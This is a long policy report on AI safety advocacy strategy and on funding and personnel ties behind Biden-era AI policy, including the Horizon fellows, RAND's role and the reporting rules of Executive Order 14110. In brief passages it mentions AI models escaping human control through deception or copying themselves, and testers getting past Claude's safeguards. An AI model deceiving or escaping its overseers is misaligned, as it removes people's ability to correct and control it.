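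Others share her suspicion that insiders trim their demands. In a reply on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a technical researcher described the policy professionals they had met as "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, and invited insiders to disagree. A reader of Leicht's newsletter drew a parallel with the scientists who sought a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s, quoting an account that said they "had to uphold, rather than question, the nuclear deterrent" to influence policy. Those scientists did get a treaty in 1963, although equally qualified scientists testified against it in Congress. The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but let them continue underground, so insiders and outsiders can both cite it in support of their case.

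The premise about money is easier to illustrate. PauseAI reported in 2026 that it had recently run a campaign across 12 national groups and held the largest AI safety protest to date, in London, but that its funds would run out in October. It argued that groups must build the capacity to use a political opening before the opening comes. Insiders make the same argument for building institutions early. The London protest drew only 300 people. More money might have brought a larger crowd, or few people may have cared enough to come.

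Polls don't settle the question, because they measure whether people agree, not how much they will do. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Elmore cited similar majorities three years earlier, and Congress passed nothing. The message may be one difficulty. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. Outsiders value the freedom to talk openly about extinction, but doing so seems to be a poor way to recruit, at least in Britain.

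Some insiders worry more that a public campaign would succeed and produce crude laws. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) answers that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that most bad rules would merely slow AI down. She thinks some of her colleagues treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god". Her answer is persuasive to someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely and bad rules mainly cause delay, but it would not persuade Cruz or Thiel, who fear what officials would do with the power regulation gives them.

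### Ngo's warning about power

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought both camps overlooked how they appeared to everyone else. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he called the safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their concerns when hiring and making grants, try to keep some research and models from being released, and recruit students. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thought the safety community did it more than most because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites.

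Ngo argued that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever the stated reason. He considered this useful, since people who want power can usually find a good argument for having it. He attributed several reactions to this resistance, including hostile journalism, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, and the rise of accelerationists. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and they rallied around open-source models. He expected struggles over power to get harder as AI became more important and people who were better at winning them joined in.

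Ngo suggested that advocates put more effort into informing the public and preventing anyone from concentrating power, because outsiders are less likely to see such work as a grab for control. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they already feared AI, since competent people would take it seriously as the evidence grew. In a later addition, he advised advocates to stop believing it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because people who believe this try to control others, meet resistance, become more worried and try to take still more control.

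His argument counts against quietly placing people in government, but also against many of the outsiders' demands. Somebody would have to decide when a pause ends and which models may go ahead, and Ngo told commenters that most proposals for safety regulation would put safety people in that position.

Several commenters pointed out that OpenAI would gain if the safety community had less influence, and that the company was itself seeking enormous power. Ngo worked there, but the post did not say so until commenters complained and he added a note, which also said OpenAI had not reviewed the post. His interest was a reason to check the argument but did not refute it. Others thought his term too broad, because it would cover someone who goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy. One commenter argued that a group does not gain power for itself by asking the government to act.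 That is true of a group with no other ties to government, but less so if its friends are likely to staff the new agency.

The most serious objection was that the resistance would have come anyway. Environmentalists make polluters pay, so polluters fight back however modestly the environmentalists behave. Accelerationists would likewise have opposed any rule that slowed AI. Ngo replied that people who disagree organise much more easily when they have an enemy. He said he knew principled libertarians who had moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024. He had no measurements of this effect, and Cruz opposed even Young's bill for a voluntary institute, which suggests that modest proposals do little to reduce opposition.

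A later review posted under Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* accepted his facts but judged the post nearly irrelevant to what advocates should do. The reviewer argued that any subject that becomes prominent in American politics also becomes partisan. Advocates need prominence to pass laws, so in the reviewer's view they have to accept some polarisation, even if they act more cooperatively.

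### Whether radicals help moderates

Outsiders also reply to insiders who find them embarrassing that a request for safety tests looks reasonable next to a demand to halt all frontier AI. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when radicals damage the whole movement's reputation. Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven large civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP as radical ones became prominent, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). It is hard to tell cause from effect in this kind of history, because a group may also turn radical when it sees moderates getting all the attention.

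*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and methods the researchers varied, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat lorries. In the climate experiment, it damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

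The radical methods made people like the first group less and the moderate group slightly more. Average support for the moderate climate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to act for it rose from 48.9 to 53.1. In both experiments the gain in support was about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

Radical aims had almost no such effect. Participants supported the moderate climate group about equally whether the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one. In the animal rights experiment, extreme aims led people to identify more with the moderates, but not to support them more. PauseAI combines a radical demand with mostly peaceful, conventional protest, and Elmore has argued that calling for a pause widens the range of policies that people will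 consider. These results give her argument little support, though such a change may take several years, and an experiment lasting one sitting could not detect it.

The evidence from real protests is weaker. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Greater awareness was not associated with greater support for climate policies. A UN climate summit overlapped with the protests, and the survey presented the two groups side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later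 published the study as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed Just Stop Oil for three years and concluded that it had been neither effective nor counterproductive with the public. The group got far more press coverage than Greenpeace. But in the researchers' July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of it and only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted (an end to new oil and gas licences). Politicians and newspapers also used the protests to justify harsher penalties for protest in general, and a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues had warned that opponents could weaken or reverse the flank effect in this way, by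 persuading people that moderates and radicals are the same group.

Other experiments suggest that the damage is mostly limited to the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive tactics turned people against the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. However, people often hear about one protest by itself, with no moderate group for comparison. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, gave 1,907 people a single news report about a climate protest and then let them donate money they had just earned. When the report was neutral, readers found radical tactics less acceptable and less effective. Those who judged a protest that way tended to give less, though the researchers treat this last result as exploratory.

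AI safety has a small radical flank so far. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A peaceful group has already been linked to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect in a 2026 attack had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but opponents could still use the connection against advocates who had nothing to do with the attack or with PauseAI.

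### Combining the two

*The invisible side of AI governance* argues that both kinds of work should exist, and gives a French poll as an example of how they can help each other. Respondents favoured international limits on AI by nine to one, which let the Center tell a political adviser that supporting such limits carried no political risk. Elmore gives an example from animal welfare in which neither group had to change its methods for the other's sake. The Good Food Institute welcomed an investment by the meat company Tyson in a start-up growing meat from cells, while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson.

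One organisation will find it hard to work with the government and campaign against it at the same time. If it attacked an official in the press, it would probably not get another meeting, and if it praised a weak rule to keep that official friendly, it would probably lose its members' trust. But one person can do first one and then the other, as Buchanan did when he left the White House and warned the public on Klein's podcast.

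If separate groups divide the work, someone might try to coordinate them so that radicals create pressure and moderates have a bill ready. A large funder is the obvious choice, because it can see what each group is doing and pay for whatever is missing, but it is also the worst choice politically. The flank effect depends on people seeing two distinct groups, and a common funder makes it easy for opponents to argue that there is only one. An official who planned a campaign with protesters would confirm the suspicion that Ngo described and probably lose the job. Elmore's attacks on insiders have lost the movement some goodwill, but they may do more to make the two groups look distinct than any joint plan would.

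That leaves a looser kind of coordination, in which the groups publicly agree on a few demands, reject violence, and otherwise work separately. Insiders would need to have a modest proposal, such as mandatory reports of serious incidents, ready when the public starts paying attention. Outsiders would have to keep asking for more without accusing insiders of betrayal for accepting less.

Young's bill shows both the promise of this approach and its main risk. The proposal was modest and had support in both parties, but in 2024 the public did not care whether it passed. Pressure from voters might have persuaded Senate Democrats to find time for it. However, Cruz opposed the bill because he thought its premise was alarmist, and a louder campaign about extinction could have convinced more Republicans that he was right.

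## Who entered the Biden administration, and who paid them

In October 2023, a programme funded by Open Philanthropy was paying a fellow in Senator Todd Young's office. The next year, Young sponsored the bill to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Cruz, who blocked the bill, complained in 2024 that fellows in federal agencies were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." People who favour working inside government would say that Young got a knowledgeable assistant at no cost to the taxpayer.

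An official's tie to a donor shows that they had an opportunity to serve the donor's aims, and it may hint at what they believe, but it does not show that they changed anything. To show that, a critic would need to find a decision that went differently because the official was there. For example, an agency might have rejected a proposal before the official arrived and adopted it afterwards, with drafts or emails recording who argued for it. The critic would also have to show that the donor wanted the change and that the official would not have argued for it without the tie.

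### Matheny and Buchanan

Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, then became head of RAND. While in the White House he recruited Ben Buchanan, who was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the hiring records, which the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the think tank's funding.

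Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits for jobs that are hard to fill. Borrowed specialists usually stay on their home institution's payroll. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government repaid the university at the end of each month. An outsider who doesn't know about the repayment might be alarmed, because an organisation with its own donors seems to be paying someone to work in the White House.

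The government reimbursed Georgetown in full for Buchanan's pay, so taxpayers bore the cost and Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET paid for none of it. The records therefore show that no donor paid him to advise the president during the period they cover. Open Philanthropy had, however, funded CSET, the research centre where he worked before he took office, and his leave from Georgetown meant he could return there. Those ties could make an official grateful to a donor, but they are much looser than a salary.

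Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The newspaper was also concerned about Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Four years later, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip export controls, which Buchanan had helped design. Together, these facts suggest that a donor's protégés wrote a policy that suited his investment.

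People at CSET were already recommending export controls in 2020, the year before Anthropic existed, so they could not have devised the idea to benefit the company. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic might still have given him a reason to want the controls to last. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity gains if Anthropic's value rises.

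The Washington Examiner itself cautions that these ties do not mean CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The October 2022 controls went beyond what CSET had recommended, which is further evidence against dictation.

The hiring shows how small the circle was. Matheny recruited from CSET, the think tank he had founded, and Saif Khan had come from there too. Specialists who have worked together tend to share assumptions, and a busy national security adviser may not hear from anyone who questions those assumptions. Open Philanthropy made this hiring possible by funding CSET's creation. That is a kind of influence, although the donor did not need to ask for anything and may not have known what the officials would recommend.

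In October 2023 Matheny, as head of RAND, told colleagues at an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He had some reason to exaggerate RAND's influence in front of his staff, but the remark is better evidence of that influence than any of his job titles, because he was in a position to know and was talking about specific policies.

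Two months later, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants tied to the new AI Safety Institute. According to VentureBeat, they were especially worried about a planned partnership with RAND, and criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for the money. Their complaint did not depend on anyone's private beliefs, because NIST's records would show whether it had held an open competition.

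### The Horizon fellows

Politico published the best-known report on personnel ties in October 2023. It found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* and called this "covertly wielding influence."

Most of the offices that attracted attention were in Congress. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was planning AI legislation with the help of three senators, Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, and each of the three had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. These congressional fellows did not serve in the Biden administration. In the executive branch, Politico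 named the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State. The figure of "more than a dozen" also includes people at think tanks, so it is not a count of those who worked for Biden.

Open Philanthropy published on its website the name, subject and host of every fellow in the first class, which started in the summer of 2022, so that class can be counted precisely. "Covertly" is therefore a poor description, even if few voters would have known where to look.

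| Placement | Working on AI | Working on biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | 1 | 2 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 |
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 |

Lisa Einstein, the only executive-branch fellow working on AI, went to the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). She had earlier led a research team for H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term. She became a senior adviser at CISA in 2023 and later its first chief artificial intelligence officer. One of the two biosecurity fellows, a lawyer specialising in weapons treaties, went to the Pentagon, and the other went to the health department. Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow at the health department had helped run its programme of free COVID tests and masks.

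Einstein moved from a temporary placement to a permanent job, which is the path Horizon hopes for. Her career also shows how a donor's money can have effects long after the grant runs out. But CISA itself decided to promote her, after watching her work for about two years.

#### Who paid and who chose

Donors paid these fellows while they worked in government. Open Philanthropy gave $2,869,940 for the first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, to cover pay, training, other running costs and grants to some of the hosts. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and took over the salaries. Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows this too, according to both Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner, so the same law can cover both a professor whose pay the government reimburses and a fellow who costs the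 government nothing.

The sums are small by Washington standards. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first class of fellows. But fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

Zwetsloot says Horizon selects the fellows, who then talk to possible hosts until both sides find a match. He described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as "really hands-off" from the start. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation before they could set up their own organisation, and that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement." The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, repeated his account.

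These replies agree, but they come from the two parties under suspicion. The first class also carried the foundation's name, as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and the foundation made grants directly to the fellows. The people were also close. Zwetsloot had helped to launch CSET and had worked briefly for OpenAI as a contractor, and Matheny at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. None of this contradicts Levine, but the funder had known the founder for years, which makes the claim that it was "hands-off" harder to accept.

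A funder decides the fellows' areas of expertise even if it never meets them. A Senate office could get a specialist in AI or biosecurity for free, but nobody was offering it a specialist in labour law on the same terms. This probably affects which subjects an office has time for. Critics cited by Politico similarly feared that the network would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

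The fellows' work supports this fear only in part. Zwetsloot's examples of it included auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One of the first fellows had researched algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in public services. The Washington Examiner found that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic predictions and heavy regulation. But it also found two whose published profiles mention export controls. One worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist in the executive branch, did research for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the controls, on how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

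Previous employers are another possible source of bias. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress to regulate AI. It would be suspicious if the licensing proposal entered Blumenthal's plans only after the fellow arrived. But Heinrich's fellow in the 2022 class had come from Nvidia, which lost sales in China because of the chip controls, so the fellows' old employers did not all have the same interests. Zwetsloot says some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

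Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake, whatever the fellows believe. It is hard to answer this objection by pointing to the fellows' good behaviour, because conflict-of-interest rules exist so that the public does not have to judge each official's character. Horizon's best reply is that hosts direct the work. That limits what a fellow can do alone, but a junior senator's office may rely mainly on the fellow to decide what AI work to do.

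#### The Banks bill

A fellow's effect is hard to measure, as a case from Congress shows. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time it had joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in writing letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and the office did not respond.

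The fellow may have proposed the bill. But hosts and fellows choose each other, so an office already worried about China will tend to pick someone who knows about chips, and would probably have written a similar bill without help. Drafts of the bill would help show what the fellow contributed. Across many offices, the fairest test would compare those that hosted a fellow with those that wanted one but weren't matched, since both groups were already interested in the subject.

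Horizon's placements have also continued beyond the administration that critics accused it of capturing. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House. The 2026 notice from Binghamton University still lists an executive-branch track and mentions a new scheme to place experienced people in executive offices "as soon as possible." Agencies under a president hostile to the safety movement would probably not accept people they regarded as the movement's agents.

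### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, with links to effective altruism. His appointment to the AI Safety Institute in 2024 caused the loudest personnel dispute of the Biden years, much of it anonymous. The main source is VentureBeat's March article *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which cited at least two unnamed people who said NIST staff were threatening to resign. Its sources also said that the choice had come directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and that employees feared Christiano's beliefs would compromise the institute's objectivity.

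Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists disagreed on the record. He told VentureBeat that the Biden AI order had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. The anonymous sources may be telling the truth, and civil servants have good reasons not to attack a cabinet secretary by name, but their account doesn't show whether a handful of people were angry or most of the agency.

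Raimondo made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety in April. The official notice, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, lists qualifications unusually close to the job. He had launched a private project similar to the institute, to have outsiders evaluate frontier models. It later became part of the nonprofit METR. Before that he ran a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people want, and he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

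He was controversial because of a forecast. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he had once put the chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity at 50 per cent. Someone who believes that might see danger in ambiguous test results. The institute's two published tests from later that year show little sign of this, since neither included a warning of imminent catastrophe. His tie to OpenAI received less attention, although the institute was about to test OpenAI's models and had at least as much reason to worry about that tie.

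An opinion piece in The Daily Beast in March 2024 cited Christiano as an example of how a "determined group of new age ideologues" was gaining influence over AI policy. Other examples included RAND and a report funded by the State Department that had recommended possible jail terms for unauthorised AI development. One of the report's co-authors denied being an effective altruist, but the piece linked him to the movement through his years on the web forum LessWrong and a past collaboration with a safety institute, though it said the nature of that work was unclear. It also counted Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, as a sign of the movement's reach because she had put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 15 per cent.

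Under this method, almost anyone who takes the risk seriously counts as evidence of infiltration. It cannot distinguish officials whom the movement placed from officials who became worried after reading the same news as everyone else. The piece is right that several safety-minded people held relevant posts at once. But the State Department had only paid for the report, which cost $250,000, and that did not commit the government to taking its advice.

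### From the administration to Anthropic

After Trump took office, several of Biden's AI officials went to work for Anthropic, whose products they had dealt with in government. Semafor reported in 2025 that the company had hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy on the National Security Council staff. Anthropic had also hired Buchanan. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that the hires annoyed Trump officials working on AI. That June, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations official, but then promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration, instead.

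Moves like these raise the suspicion that officials went easy on a future employer. Kelly's case is the most delicate, because she ran the office that tested Anthropic's models. Her office's published work does not suggest favouritism, since it openly reported how easily testers got past Claude's safeguards. The office also could not block a release, so it had no approval to offer in exchange for a job.

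Buchanan and Chhabra worked on policies that Anthropic liked, including the chip controls. But Buchanan already thought computing power was important before he entered government, when Anthropic barely existed. A company that wants chip controls will naturally hire the people who know most about them, and their White House jobs were ending anyway. Knowing when each of them first discussed a job with Anthropic would help show whether the company was rewarding them for their work in government or simply recruiting experts. If either changed position on something that mattered to Anthropic soon after such a conversation, that would be serious evidence of a reward.

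Whatever anyone's motives, hiring former officials also gave Anthropic their knowledge of how agencies work and whom to call. But some of these hires made the company less welcome in a Republican White House. A firm that was only buying influence would have hired more Republicans, and Anthropic had just turned one down for its most important lobbying job. It did employ some policy staff with Republican backgrounds, and Jack Clark told The Information that another government relations hire was coming.

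### Investors in the second Trump administration

Under Trump, the outsiders who entered government came mostly from industry. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Andreessen is a member. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, lists others from Andreessen's firm. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner there for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at the firm for more than 16 years, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

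Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was a managing director of Scale AI until January 2025. His financial disclosure, in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, shows $751,000 in salary and bonus from the company and a capital gain of between $1 million and $5 million on its shares. He also kept stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million. The filing does not establish that he favoured Scale AI, just as Buchanan's papers do not establish that Buchanan favoured Anthropic. But Kratsios's financial interest was far more direct, because he held options in an AI company himself, while Buchanan had worked at a think tank whose donor had invested in one.

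Anyone who thinks Buchanan's background proves capture should therefore be more worried about these appointments. Trump was open about wanting people from the industry, however, which makes their conflicts of interest easier to challenge but does not remove them. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with appointments and policy. Voters could see whom the president was listening to, which was less true of a fellow in a Senate office.

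Officials have also continued to leave government for AI companies. Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at Andreessen's firm, served as acting chief AI officer at the health department and joined OpenAI in March 2026. His move resembles Kelly's, and neither proves capture without evidence about a particular decision.

There are at least claims that Andreessen Horowitz influenced government decisions. The Revolving Door Project, citing Bloomberg, reports that the firm helped influence the contents of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. A former White House official also told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, could veto any proposal on AI. The official is anonymous, so this claim deserves the same caution as the story of a revolt at NIST, but it is more specific and so easier to check. If McCune had a veto, White House files should contain at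 least one proposal that officials supported until he objected.

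## What safety groups asked for and what the Biden AI order did

The Biden AI order is a good test of whether safety advocates wrote federal policy. RAND acknowledges that it contributed to the order, and six weeks before Biden signed it, a RAND researcher gave a Senate subcommittee a list of what he wanted, which readers can compare with the final text.

### RAND's part in the drafting

Brendan Bordelon of Politico first reported in December 2023 that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of the order, on safety and security. Cruz's letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, summarises Bordelon's findings. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

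In 2025, a RAND spokesperson gave a similar account to Fox News for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, saying that Jason Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. This is compatible with Matheny's remark to staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a coming executive action, because he was talking about the researchers' work, not his own.

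These accounts agree that RAND helped but disagree about how much. They also don't establish who had the ideas. Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that helping officials carry out their own priorities would have been "technical assistance," but that RAND had become an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions itself. The distinction is useful, but applying it would require knowing what officials planned before they heard from RAND.

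Bordelon did not think it unusual for former officials to advise the White House from a think tank. Alstott had worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office before he joined RAND. Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that he was more concerned about RAND's links to effective altruism, a movement he associated with the leading AI companies. He had obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about RAND's AI work, but he said even critics thought most of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger.

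*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, led the order's creation, and that he and Biden believed the big technology companies had become arrogant. So RAND was not in charge, and Reed seems unlikely to have set out to protect those companies. He could still have accepted RAND's language on subjects his own staff knew less well.

### Alstott's six recommendations

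Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony of 19 September 2023. The table compares Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, with *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners had to report clusters. Commerce was to propose identity checks and reports for foreign cloud customers | Good on reporting, partial on customers, none on a duty to secure clusters |
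| Developers of powerful models must protect them from theft, perhaps above 10^26 training operations | Developers had to report how they protected models, above the same number of operations | Partial: no minimum level of security |
| Independent assessors must examine frontier models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers had to report the results of safety tests, including their own | Weak: no independent assessment and no power to hold a model back |
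| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Section 4 had companies report to the government but created no safe harbour | None in section 4 |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it must check their customers | Officials were to write a screening framework, which included customer checks | Good on subject, but mostly voluntary |
| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same framework covered screening. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that followed it | Good on subject, but binding only through research grants |

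Cruz's claim is fairly accurate if "captures" means that the order dealt with similar subjects, but wrong if it means that the order did what Alstott asked. The order imposed only one of his proposed requirements on American companies nearly intact, the duty to report computing clusters, and even that version was more lenient. Alstott gave 10,000 advanced chips as an example of a cluster that companies should have to report. The order set the reporting threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which would have taken roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the leading chips of 2023, depending on the number format.

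The best evidence of RAND's influence is the figure of 10^26 operations, which two people are unlikely to choose independently. Alstott said it was several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system. But he had come to RAND straight from the White House, so he and the officials may have taken the number from the same earlier discussions.

Some other ideas were older than his testimony. The cloud provisions built on an executive order about foreign hackers that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Seven companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and protect them from theft.

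The order matches the third recommendation least closely, and that recommendation would have given the government the most power. Alstott compared it to federal reviews of rocket launches. Assessors would examine a model before training, during training and before release, and developers might have to fix any problems before continuing. If RAND had been able to dictate section 4, this proposal would probably have survived.

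### How section 4 worked

Biden used the Defense Production Act to require the reports on AI models. This Korean War law lets presidents speed up the supply of goods for national defence. He did not specify in the order which part of the act he was using. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), thought the most relevant part was a little-known power to collect information for studies of American industry.

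Commerce confirmed this in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) the following September. This part of the act lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These are strong investigative powers, but they do not let it forbid a product.

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to. These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The last is a characteristic fear of the safety movement, and its inclusion is one of the clearest signs of the movement's thinking in the order.

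Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer had to report:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and how they were protected;
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to reduce the risks.

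NIST was to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, companies did not have to run new tests, but they had to report any they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any large training run or computing cluster they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Buchanan said some chief executives had estimated a single day, although they may have been thinking of one reply to the survey.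 Trump rescinded the order four months after Commerce proposed the rule.

Suppose a company had reported that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Officials could have asked for details, told the president, warned other agencies and urged the company to wait. But section 4 gave them no power to require a delay, and the company could have released the model without violating the order, so long as it had reported truthfully.

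Commerce also wanted the reports to show whether models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether the defence industry needed to prepare for enemies who misused them. It said the reports would also help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of these models. Few safety advocates wanted the government to do that, so the passage is good evidence for critics who say that security agencies used the cause for their own purposes. But the passage also has a simple legal explanation. A rule based on the Defense Production Act has to serve national defence, so Commerce's lawyers had to describe AI models as supplies the defence industry might need. If Congress had passed a law on AI safety, the lawyers could have given safety as the reason for the rule.

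The choice of law also kept the reports secret. The act forbids officials to publish companies' confidential information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This protected trade secrets and details that might help a thief, but it also prevented voters from knowing whether a company had reported something alarming or whether officials had responded.

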